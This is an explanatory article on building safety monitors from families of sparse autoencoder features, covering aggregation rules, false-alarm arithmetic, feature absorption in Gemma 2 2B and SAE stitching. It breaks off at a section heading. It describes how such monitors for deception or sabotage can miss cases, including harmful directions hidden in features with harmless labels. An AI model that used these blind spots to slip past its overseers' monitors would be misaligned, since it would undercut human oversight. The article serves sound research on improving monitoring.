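# Monitoring a concept with a family of sparse autoencoder features

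## What a feature family is and how it becomes a monitor

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into interpretable parts called features. Many features fire on text about one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, scam emails or mistakes in computer code. Others fire on text about deception or biological weapons, and these could serve as a safety alarm if someone monitors them while the model runs and steps in when one becomes active. A single feature often misses cases of its concept, so researchers group related features and monitor the group. A feature family is any set of features that someone assigns to one concept, regardless of how they chose the set.

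### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long vector of numbers $x$, called the activation. A single number in $x$ rarely identifies a concept, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual explanation, superposition, which is that a network represents more separate properties than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them have to overlap.

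An SAE tries to undo the overlap in two steps. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a simple version on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model of that year. Its encoder computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature's activation is therefore never negative, and it stays at zero unless $x$ lines up with $e_i$ well enough to overcome the offset. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

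$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the thing it adds to the rebuilt activation when it fires. If feature 7 has activation 2, feature 40 has activation 0.5 and every other feature is silent, the result is $b + 2d_7 + 0.5d_{40}$. Training adjusts all of these vectors to make the following quantity small, on average over a great deal of text:

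$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises a poor rebuild. The second penalises activity, which drives most features to zero on any given token. Some later designs drop that penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. Either way, the dictionary, the full set of features, can be very large while few features are active at once. The largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a token.

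In that work, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error, $x - \hat{x}$. A monitor that reads only features misses anything in that error. A larger dictionary doesn't reduce the error evenly, either. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which the contexts that were difficult for smaller dictionaries largely remained difficult for larger ones. If a harmful concept appears in such a context, adding features may not help much.

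A feature is only a number that a network computes, whereas a concept is a quality, defined by people, that an input or the model's state has or lacks. To connect them, researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature fires and ask a language model what those texts have in common. The resulting label ("scam emails", say) is a guess based entirely on cases where the feature fired.

### Why anyone would monitor this way

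Such a monitor is appealing partly because it adds little computation. It reads activations the model already computes, whereas asking a language model to judge each text requires another run. Tillman and Mossing (2025) make this point for monitoring at OpenAI in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*.

But a dense probe offers the same saving without an SAE. It is a linear classifier trained on the full activation $x$. It learns a weight for each entry of $x$ from labelled examples and reports the concept when the weighted sum passes a threshold. Because it uses the full activation, it can also use information that the SAE leaves in its error, so there must be some other reason to use an SAE.

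One reason to build a monitor from SAE features is that the features are learned without labelled data. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) describes the hope that single SAE units could serve as concept detectors with no further supervision, but suggests that the sparsity penalty may make them less effective by suppressing weak responses and shrinking strong ones. Another reason is that a dictionary can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues regard this as the real strength of SAEs, and concede that simpler methods did better in two large comparisons where the concept was known beforehand.

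The evidence on known concepts is mixed. Tillman and Mossing found that, on ChatGPT-4o activations, probes on SAE features beat probes on raw activations, provided the SAE probes used each feature's highest value across all the tokens of a text. Still, a developer who knows the concept and has good labels should treat the dense probe as the method to beat. The case for features is stronger when labels are scarce or people need to inspect what triggered the monitor.

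### What silence has to mean

An alarm that catches most cases is useful for everyday moderation, but a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, requires more. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published sketches of safety cases. One describes a hypothetical developer who uses SAE features to monitor a model that might be capable of sabotage.

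The imagined developer lists concepts that bear on sabotage, including deception and malign plans. A weaker model labels the features in the dictionary, and the developer keeps those whose labels match a listed concept. The developer also adds candidates from experiments that prompt or push the monitored model to misbehave. People then review the candidates by hand and pick out features "of high concern", such as intent to carry out a harmful plan. If one of these features fires during use, the session ends.

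The argument depends on a claim about the other case, in which none of them fires. The developer has to show that reasoning of high concern does not take place while all the high-concern features stay silent. Anthropic offers the sketch as a hypothetical and says that none of its sketches fully succeeds. The logic is worth spelling out all the same, because it runs opposite to most evidence about features. Two statements are easy to confuse:

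- If the feature fires, the concept is present.
- If the concept is present, the feature fires.

Templeton and colleagues call the first property specificity, and they tested it by having a language model rate texts on which a feature was active. They had more difficulty quantifying the second property, which lets an observer infer from an inactive feature that the concept is absent. A feature's strongest examples cannot establish this property because they exclude texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature.

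A monitor's coverage, or recall, is the share of true instances of the concept on which it fires. Its false-alarm rate is the share of inputs without the concept on which it fires. For a single feature, "fires" may mean any activation above zero or above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged.

The higher a monitor's coverage, the stronger the evidence that the concept is absent when the monitor doesn't fire. Suppose 100 inputs in every million contain the concept. A monitor with 60% coverage misses 40 of them, and one with 95% coverage misses 5. But those 5 may differ from the 95 it catches. If the monitor misses every request in one language, or every instance of one kind of plan, then its failure to fire on those inputs is almost no evidence that the concept is absent, even if its average coverage is high.

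A feature that is easy to interpret can still miss many of the texts it should fire on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. For each feature, they gathered 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poorly written new texts apparently don't explain the misses. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the missed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

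Most features did well, but the test is easy to pass. The new texts imitate cases that the feature already catches, so a feature that responds only to bluntly worded harmful requests could score perfectly and miss all the polite ones. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out features for which they could not find enough examples in 2 million tokens, and a monitor for rare and serious harm may depend on such features.

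### From one feature to a family

Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. They said it represented a broad variety of code errors but did not claim that it covered them all. They suspected that many features represent different kinds of error, so anyone building a monitor for code errors would have reason to look for the others.

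A single feature can miss part of a concept for several reasons. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, a more specific one "has absorbed its direction". Designs that keep only the $K$ largest activations also create competition, where a feature can respond to a text but still be set to zero because $K$ others responded more strongly. Tillman and Mossing replaced that rule with a fixed threshold when they built their probes, so that each feature's activation no longer depended on the others.

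Researchers often start from labelled data when assembling a family. *SAFER* (2025) is a typical example for reward models, which score answers during training. It compares feature activations on preferred and rejected answers to safety-related prompts, keeps the features with large differences, and uses GPT-4o to rate each feature's relevance to safety. Only features with the top rating of 5 enter the family.

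This kind of recipe needs texts on which the features fire. Goldowsky-Dill points out that this is a problem for Anthropic's sketch, because a high-concern feature must almost never fire on benign text, or the alarm would be useless. But developers usually need examples of a feature firing to label it, so they have to produce convincing bad behaviour to find the features that would detect it.

### Four ways to turn a family into one score

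After choosing the members of the family $S$, the monitor's designer has to decide how to combine their activations into an alarm. Four rules cover most of the possibilities.

| Rule | The alarm sounds when | What the builder must set |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | $f_i(x) > t_i$ for at least one $i$ in $S$ | a threshold for each member |
| Sum | $\sum_{i \in S} f_i(x) > t$ | one threshold |
| Trained weighted sum | $\sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x) + c > 0$ | weights and an offset, from labelled examples |
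| Projection | $\lVert P_S(x - b)\rVert > t$ | one threshold |

The any-member rule is the easiest to explain to an outsider, since each alarm can be traced to a particular feature, but it misses weak evidence spread across several members. If three members each reach 0.4 and each has a threshold of 1, the rule raises no alarm, whereas their sum is 1.2 and would pass a threshold of 1. Summing can cause false alarms, however, because twenty members that each activate at 0.06 on a harmless text also add up to 1.2. A member with large activations will also dominate the sum, even if it is a poor guide to the concept.

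Training the weights deals with both problems but requires labelled texts. The result is a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses only $k$ selected features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) runs the labelled texts through the model and the SAE, then averages each feature's activation separately over the texts with the concept and those without it. It ranks the features by the absolute difference between the two averages and trains a classifier on the top $k$. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects features in the same way. With $k = 1$, the procedure searches for the single best feature, as *A is for Absorption* (2024) did. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports probes with 1, 20 and 100 features, which it selects by mutual information, a measure of how much a feature's firing reveals about the label.

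Because the ranking uses absolute differences, it may select some features that fire more on texts without the concept, and these get negative weights. A k-sparse probe can thus include features that don't represent harmful intent, and one that fires strongly can cancel the evidence from the other features.

None of these three rules can distinguish two texts if every member is zero on both, whatever the weights. Projection avoids this problem by skipping the encoder. It measures how much of the activation lies in the span of the members' decoder directions, which is the set of all their weighted sums. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $D_S$ and are linearly independent, the projection matrix is $P_S = D_S(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}D_S^\top$.

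For example, suppose a single feature's encoder measures the component of $x$ along a unit vector $d$ and subtracts 0.5 before the ReLU, and let $b$ be zero. An activation with a component of 0.4 along $d$ gives a feature value of zero but a projection of length 0.4, which a threshold of 0.3 would catch. However, unrelated features with overlapping directions also contribute to the projection, and its length is the same whether the component is along $d$ or $-d$. Each independent direction added to the family widens the span. Once the family has as many independent directions as $x$ has dimensions, the span is the whole space, and the score measures only the size of the activation.

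In the table, $x$ is a single token, but real inputs have many. The builder must choose between reading the last token, averaging over all tokens, and taking the highest value at any token. The highest value suits an alarm, since one incriminating sentence in a long document should count. But a long harmless document also has more chances to set off the alarm, so a false-alarm rate means little unless its unit is given (per token, per message or per conversation).

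### The arithmetic of adding members

Under the any-member rule, adding a feature never reduces coverage if each member's threshold stays fixed. How much it adds depends on how much its instances overlap with those the family already covers. Suppose three features cover 60%, 25% and 10% of the instances of a concept. If the three sets of instances are separate, the family covers 95%. If the two smaller sets lie inside the largest, the family still covers only 60%. If the features fire independently of one another, the family misses $0.40 \times 0.75 \times 0.90 = 27\%$ and covers 73%. The individual figures are the same in all three cases, so measuring the family's coverage requires running all its features on the same labelled instances.

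False alarms follow the same rule. Suppose that each of twenty features fires on 0.1% of harmless inputs. One feature alone produces 1,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs. Together, the twenty produce 20,000 if no two ever fire on the same input. If they fire independently, the total is still about 19,800, because events this rare seldom coincide by chance. The total stays near 1,000 only if the features fire on nearly all the same harmless inputs.

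The people who read the alarms care about how many are genuine. Suppose there are 100 harmful inputs for every million harmless ones. A single feature with 60% coverage and a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises 1,060 alarms, of which 60 are genuine, or about one in 18. The family of twenty may raise 20,000 false alarms, so even if it catches all 100 harmful inputs, only one alarm in 201 would be genuine. The builder can raise the thresholds until the whole family produces only 1,000 false alarms. If the members' false alarms don't overlap, this limits each member to about 50 per million harmless inputs instead of 1,000. The higher thresholds may also lose some of the coverage that the new members added. A fair test therefore compares the family with its best single member at the same false-alarm rate.

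For any such family, we need to know whether grouping features recovers the coverage that a single feature loses, after accounting for the extra false alarms, and how to tell whether any features are missing. Labelled instances can answer the first question, at least for the kinds of instance that someone thought to collect. The second is harder because nothing in the score shows that a feature is missing. Templeton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had no estimate of how many features their model contained and did not know how they would tell if they had found them all.

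## The first-letter experiment: a feature that misses the word "short"

The best-documented case of a feature failing to activate on its own concept involves spelling. *A is for Absorption*, in which David Chanin and colleagues coined the term feature absorption, tests how well SAE features detect a word's first letter. No one needs to monitor first letters for safety, but the right answer is known for every word, so a researcher can count every miss, which is hardly possible for harmful intent.

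### A toy model of the cause

Chanin and colleagues began with artificial data whose features they already knew. They defined four "true features", each a fixed direction in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the others. Each input was the sum of the directions of the true features present in it. True feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They then trained an SAE with four features on this data. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each, with no mistakes.

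The next version of the experiment was the same except that true feature 1 could appear only together with true feature 0, though still in 5% of inputs. Words have the same kind of hierarchy: every instance of "short" starts with S, but most words that start with S aren't "short". Learned feature 0 now fired when true feature 0 appeared without true feature 1. When both appeared, learned feature 1 fired instead, and its decoder direction had become the sum of the two true directions.

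The sparsity penalty explains the change. Call the true directions $u_0$ and $u_1$, and let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 say how much of $u_0$ learned feature 1 has absorbed. The proof in *A is for Absorption* considers encoder vectors $e$ and decoder directions $d$ of this form, with no offsets:

$$e_0 = u_0 - \delta u_1, \qquad e_1 = u_1, \qquad d_0 = u_0, \qquad d_1 = u_1 + \delta u_0$$

If the input is $u_0$ alone, learned feature 0 has activation 1, learned feature 1 has activation 0, and the rebuild is exact. If the input is $u_0 + u_1$, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the result is

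$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,u_0 + (u_1 + \delta u_0) = u_0 + u_1$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for any $\delta$, and the solutions differ only in their penalty. The proof uses the sum of the activations as the penalty, which is 1 for the first input and $2-\delta$ for the second. In the toy data, 20% of inputs contain true feature 0 without true feature 1, and 5% contain both. The average penalty is $0.20 + 0.05(2-\delta)$, which falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Training therefore pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where learned feature 0 doesn't activate when true feature 1 is present. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, and $d_1$ grows longer as it absorbs. This makes the reduction smaller, but the penalty for an input with both true features still falls from 2 to about 1.41.

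True feature 0 is present in 25% of inputs. Learned feature 0 fires only when true feature 0 is present, but it misses 20% of those cases, or 5% of all inputs. Adding learned feature 1 to the family restores full coverage without causing false alarms, because true feature 1 never appears without true feature 0.

In a version of the toy model where the strength of true feature 0 varied, learned feature 0 sometimes fired weakly when true feature 1 was also present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. With true feature 0 at strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75, learned feature 0 had activations of 0.22, 0.12 and zero, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would have missed all three. In another version, true feature 1 appeared on its own in 5% of its occurrences. Learned feature 1 fired in those cases too, at 0.95, so adding it to the family would cause false alarms.

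Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features doesn't prevent absorption either. The team trained an SAE with such a limit on twelve true features, and the same pattern appeared. Absorption helps there because it leaves room under the limit for another feature, which improves the reconstruction.

### What happens on "short" in Gemma 2 2B

For a real model, Chanin and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind has published for the Gemma 2 models. They took the dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Each prompt gave the model a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word to complete in the same way. The researchers read the activation at the new word. They trained a dense probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested on the rest. From each SAE they then picked, for each letter,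 the feature whose encoder vector had the highest cosine with the probe's direction. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.)

They scored features by F1, which combines coverage with precision, the share of firings that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

No SAE matched the dense probe. The letter features' errors depended on sparsity, measured by $L_0$, the average number of features active on a token. At a low $L_0$, the features were precise but missed many words. As $L_0$ rose, they caught more words but also fired on more wrong ones. The average F1 was highest at an $L_0$ of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, but the best $L_0$ varied by letter. The feature for the rare letter Z, for instance, did best in the sparsest SAEs.

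Feature 6510, in a layer-3 SAE with 16,000 features and an $L_0$ of 59, looks like a decent detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't activate on the token "short", even though the model can spell the word and the dense probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085 activates instead, and it responds to variants of the word "short" and little else.

Feature 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on words where that feature is active, so the two add roughly the same amount of the "starts with S" direction to the rebuilt activation.

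That evidence is only geometric, and a component can be present in an activation without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, the researchers set one feature at a time to zero and measured how far this lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the wrong letters. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the model's computation so that the SAE itself did not change the answer. On "short", removing feature 1085 had an effect above 6, while every other feature's effect was well below 0.5. When they took the probe's direction out of feature 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model uses the feature's small "starts with S" component, not the rest of what the feature represents, to identify the first letter of "short".

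Edits to the letter features support the same conclusion. The team turned off the feature for a word's true first letter and turned on the feature for another letter chosen at random, to see whether the model would change its answer. In the best SAEs this worked fairly well on average, but the edit completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect for others.

Feature 1085 is a problem for anyone who builds a family from labels. A person or a language model that reads its examples will call it the "short" feature, and that label doesn't suggest that it belongs with "starts with S".

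### Separating split features from holes

A large dictionary may have several features for one letter, and a fair test should use all of them before counting a miss. Chanin and colleagues find them with $k$-sparse probes. They train a classifier on the whole dictionary, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keep the $k$ features with the largest weights. They raise $k$ from 1 to 15 and treat an added feature as a genuine split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

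In one layer-0 SAE, for example, the letter L is split between feature 7112, which fires on words with a lower-case l, and feature 7657, which fires on words with a capital L. Adding the second feature raises F1 by about 0.08, and each feature after that adds less than 0.01. For N, even the second feature adds less than 0.01. Splits like the one for L do little harm to a monitor because both features are easy to find and name.

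Only then do the researchers look for absorption. They collect the words that the dense probe gets right and on which every one of the split features is silent. (Where a letter has more than 200 such misses, they sample 200.) On each word they estimate the effect of removing each active feature. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The rate for a letter is then

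$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the dense probe classifies correctly}}$$

This miss rate therefore measures the instances missed by a whole family of the obvious features, not by a single feature. The family-building step can't add the missing features, because a feature for one word raises F1 too little to pass the 0.03 test. If a family has perfect precision and 90% coverage, its F1 is 0.947, and a new feature that catches another 0.2% of the instances raises that by about 0.001. A developer who stops adding features when the score stops improving will stop long before reaching features like 1085.

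### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. They consider their figures an underestimate because the metric misses cases where two or more features absorb the letter together or where the main feature fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a feature at the original word changes little.

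*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, avoids that last problem by dropping the removal step. It measures how much the main features contribute to the activation's component along the probe direction. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapted this version for 36 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using nearly 169,000 tokens. Some use ReLU, and others are Top-K SAEs, which keep only the $K$ largest activations. The rate was 22–32% in the Top-K SAEs with 65,000 features and an $L_0$ of 20 to 40, but at most 2.4% in every Top-K SAE with an $L_0$ of 160 or more.

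It would be natural to conclude that a monitor should use a less sparse SAE. The results for the main letter feature in the 65,000-feature Top-K SAEs, averaged over the letters, show the cost:

| Features active per token ($L_0$) | Precision | F1 | Letter's tokens on which only a narrower feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 35% |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 4% |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0% |

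At an $L_0$ of 640 the holes are gone, but the average letter feature now fires on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. The S feature stops missing S words largely because it no longer distinguishes S from other letters. Increasing the number of active features can also make coverage worse in some respects. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that rare features in Top-K SAEs for GPT-2 became more likely to drop out under paraphrase as $K$ grew.

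A low absorption rate can also hide poor coverage. The ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8% absorption, but in the sparsest of them the main features fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens. The misses didn't count as absorbed because no other feature had taken over the letter. Anyone choosing an SAE for a monitor should therefore look at coverage and use the absorption rate to explain the missed tokens. Chanin and colleagues concluded that tuning size and sparsity would not solve the problem, and later designs such as Matryoshka and tree-structured SAEs change the training instead.

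### What the missing members look like

Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted about 79 absorbing features per letter in the 65,000-feature Top-K SAE with an $L_0$ of 40, which is too many for a developer to add easily by hand. Each accounts for only about 1% of what the main features miss, and it takes 26 of them to cover half of the absorbed tokens.

Absorbing features are also hard to find by direction. In most of the cases that Chanin and colleagues detected, the absorbing feature had a cosine of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and about 130 of 16,000 random directions in that space would have a cosine above 0.05 with the probe by chance. Real features aren't random directions, so this is only a rough guide, but a search that accepts everything above 0.05 would probably include many features unrelated to the letter.

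Adding the absorbing features also causes more false alarms than the toy model suggests. In the toy, the absorbing feature fires only where the concept is present. Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined 7,067 absorbing features and found that about half of the tokens they fire on begin with a different letter. Many of the features stand for a word together with its translations, so one that fires on "love" also fires on "aime" and "amor". In a smaller SAE, the main feature for S missed 682 test tokens, and a single feature for the letter sequence "st" absorbed 306 of them. Adding the "st" feature would catch those 306, but only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. The others include "estanding" and "RestController". Under the any-member rule, nearly half of the tokens it fires on would be false alarms.

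The study presents this as a correction to the original account, in which a narrow concept inside a broad one absorbs it. It describes absorption as an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. Part of its evidence is that none of the 7,067 absorbing features fires mainly where the main feature fires. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main feature by definition does not fire on the absorbed tokens, which makes the result likely. The tokens from other letters are better evidence, and they also fit the toy version in which true feature 1 sometimes appeared alone and absorption was only partial.

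Some of the tokens a feature misses aren't picked up by any other feature. For each letter, the study also took the narrowest feature that fires on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Over all the SAEs, only 19% of what these features missed was absorbed. Many of the other misses were non-English words. Among Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber" and that the dense probe classified correctly, the main features for B missed 84, and another feature had absorbed only one of those. The model represents the first letter of these words weakly. A dense probe on the full activation can still detect it, but the features don't, so adding more of them to the family can't recover these cases.

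In a Top-K SAE, the main feature can have a positive score and still not fire, because only the $K$ highest scores are kept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at tokens on which a narrower feature fired and the main one didn't. With $K$ set to 20, the main feature's score before the cut was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random feature. A monitor that compared these scores with a fixed threshold, as Tillman and Mossing did with their probes, might catch some of the words that the main feature misses because of the cut. Zhang, Lin and colleagues don't report how many false alarms that would cause.

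### From spelling to safety concepts

Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a case where absorption would matter, because a developer needs to know that a feature for deception tracks the whole concept. Yet nobody seems to have published a measurement of absorption for deception, harmful intent or any other safety concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists absorption among the usual tests of an SAE, but the standard absorption test still uses first letters. The metric has also had less scrutiny than others in the *SAEBench* suite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the suite's measurements for noise and validity but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't measure general quality.

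Research on word meanings can't directly replace the first-letter experiment. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies families of nouns, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, in a small model called Pythia-160m. It mainly uses "absorption" for the reverse process, in which one shared direction for fruit replaces separate features for each kind. A dictionary with that problem would lack the narrow features, but its broad feature might still respond to every kind of fruit.

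There is still a reason to expect the first-letter result to carry over to safety concepts, although nobody has shown that it does. The toy-model argument needs only a hierarchy and a reward for sparsity, and safety concepts have hierarchies. For example, a request for help with making a nerve agent is always a harmful request. If the dictionary has a feature for nerve agents, training can reduce activity by adding the "harmful request" direction to that feature. The general feature for harmful requests would then fail to fire on one of the worst cases.

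This problem might be less serious for harmful requests than in the spelling test, for two reasons. "Short" is a single token, but a harmful request spans many, and a monitor that takes the highest value can catch the request if its general feature fires on just one of them. A reviewer would also surely include a nerve-agent feature in a family for harmful requests. A harder case is a feature that has a harmless label, such as an ordinary chemical or a slang term, but carries the harmful direction in some contexts. A search by label would miss it, as it misses the "short" feature, and adding it to the family would trigger the monitor on every innocent use.

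A developer could look for such features without a dense probe or removal experiments. For each letter, Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted the tokens starting with that letter on which the main features did not fire but some other feature did, including only features with at least half of their firings on that letter. Across the Top-K SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based absorption rate. It needs only activations and labels, so it would also work for harmful requests, provided the labelled set includes the kind of requests that the general feature misses.

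## Matching features across small and large dictionaries

In Gemma 2 2B, the feature for "short" carries part of the "starts with S" direction, and this kind of absorption becomes more common as dictionaries grow. A smaller dictionary for the same layer may have no feature for "short", which would make its "starts with S" feature more likely to activate on the word. A monitor that combined features from several dictionaries might therefore catch some cases that a single dictionary misses, but its builder would need to know which features correspond across dictionaries.

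Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, start from two earlier findings that seem to conflict. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature that fired on base64, a way of writing any data as plain characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text within base64, which was the original example of feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. So a larger dictionary can split a smaller one's features or add new ones.

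### Adding one feature at a time

To tell these cases apart, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which moves features from one SAE into another and measures how the reconstruction changes. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of features each time from 768 to 98,304. They also compared two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

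The basic step takes a single feature $j$ from the larger SAE and adds its contribution to the smaller SAE's output:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along $d_j$. If the smaller SAE misses that component entirely, adding the feature removes a squared error of 4. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs it, adding the feature counts it twice and creates a squared error of 4. The change in error therefore shows whether the feature adds information the smaller SAE lacks.

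Testing every combination of features this way would take far too long, so the researchers looked for a shortcut. For each feature in the larger dictionary, they computed its highest cosine with any decoder direction in the smaller one:

$$s_j = \max_i \frac{d_j \cdot d_i}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_i\|}$$

They call a feature "novel" if $s_j$ falls below a threshold and a "reconstruction" feature if it lies above. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Bussmann and Leask, in a 2024 post about the same experiments called *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, describe 0.7 as a somewhat arbitrary choice near the point where most features change from lowering the error to raising it. They give the counts for adding each of the 1,536 features of one GPT-2 dictionary to the 768-feature dictionary:

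| | Novel (cosine 0.7 or less) | Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding it lowers the error | 628 | 281 |
| Adding it raises the error | 29 | 598 |

A low cosine is a good sign that a feature adds new information, since 96% of the novel features lowered the error. A high cosine is a weaker sign that a feature is redundant, since 281 of the 909 features that lowered the error had a close match in the smaller dictionary. Discarding close matches as duplicates would lose those 281 features.

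Retraining alone can also leave some features unmatched, but this explains only a small part of the result. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a match above 0.7 when the two dictionaries were the same size, compared with 57% here.

### Connected groups as families

Adding a reconstruction feature usually makes the output worse unless you also remove its counterpart. To find the counterparts, Leask and colleagues built a bipartite graph that links a feature in the small dictionary to a feature in the large one when their cosine similarity is above the threshold. Features linked directly or through other features form a group, and the small dictionary's members of the group can be swapped for the large dictionary's members. Most single swaps raised the error slightly but left fewer features active per token. By adding the novel features and then swapping the groups, the researchers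 could move gradually from one dictionary size to the next.

Each connected group can also serve as a feature family that spans two dictionary sizes. The simplest groups contain one feature from each dictionary, such as the two GPT-2 features for the word "with", whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Other groups contain a broad feature and the narrower ones it splits into. In the discussion under the post, the researchers report that a single weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary splits into features for individual days in the 49,152-feature dictionary, along with some that cover several days. A developer starting from a feature for Monday could follow the links to the weekday feature and then to one for Tuesday.

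The links don't always reach every member, however. The weekday feature's direction is close to the mean of the individual days' directions. If a broad direction is exactly the mean of $n$ narrower ones, which all have length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with each other, its cosine with each of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

Two narrow features at right angles ($c = 0$) would each have a cosine of 0.71 with the broad one and just pass the threshold. Three such features would each have a cosine of 0.58 and fail. For seven features, such as the days of the week, to pass, $c$ must be at least about 0.41. The more features a concept splits into, the more similar they must be for this method to find them. Those that fail would count as novel even though the smaller dictionary has a feature for the whole concept.

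Groups can also contain features with little in common. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features that both link to a third can be at right angles to each other, and a chain of several links can connect features that are even further apart. A group is therefore a list of candidates for a family, and someone still has to check what each feature fires on.

### What a single size leaves out

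The 1,536-feature dictionary has a feature for the phrase "make sure" that has no counterpart in the 768-feature one. The nearest features there respond to "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to words about protection and security, with cosine similarities of 0.35 or less. The smaller dictionary's average reconstruction error is 3.29 on tokens where the "make sure" feature fires and 2.70 elsewhere. In the larger dictionary, the gap is about half as wide. A family drawn from the smaller dictionary can't include this feature because the information is in the reconstruction error.

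The next larger dictionary has the same problem. Leask and colleagues found novel features at each of the four doublings in dictionary size from 768 to 12,288, and the average error was still falling at 98,304. Even far larger dictionaries can lack features for rare instances.

The smaller family may still catch every instance of a concept even when the larger dictionary has a novel feature. If the concept is giving instructions, for example, the small dictionary may have a feature that fires on instructions in general, including those that contain "make sure". Stitching measures how well the features rebuild the activation, whereas monitoring depends on which labelled instances at least one member of the family fires on. Even when two features closely match in direction, one may fire on a few instances that the other misses.

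### Why the largest dictionary isn't the best one

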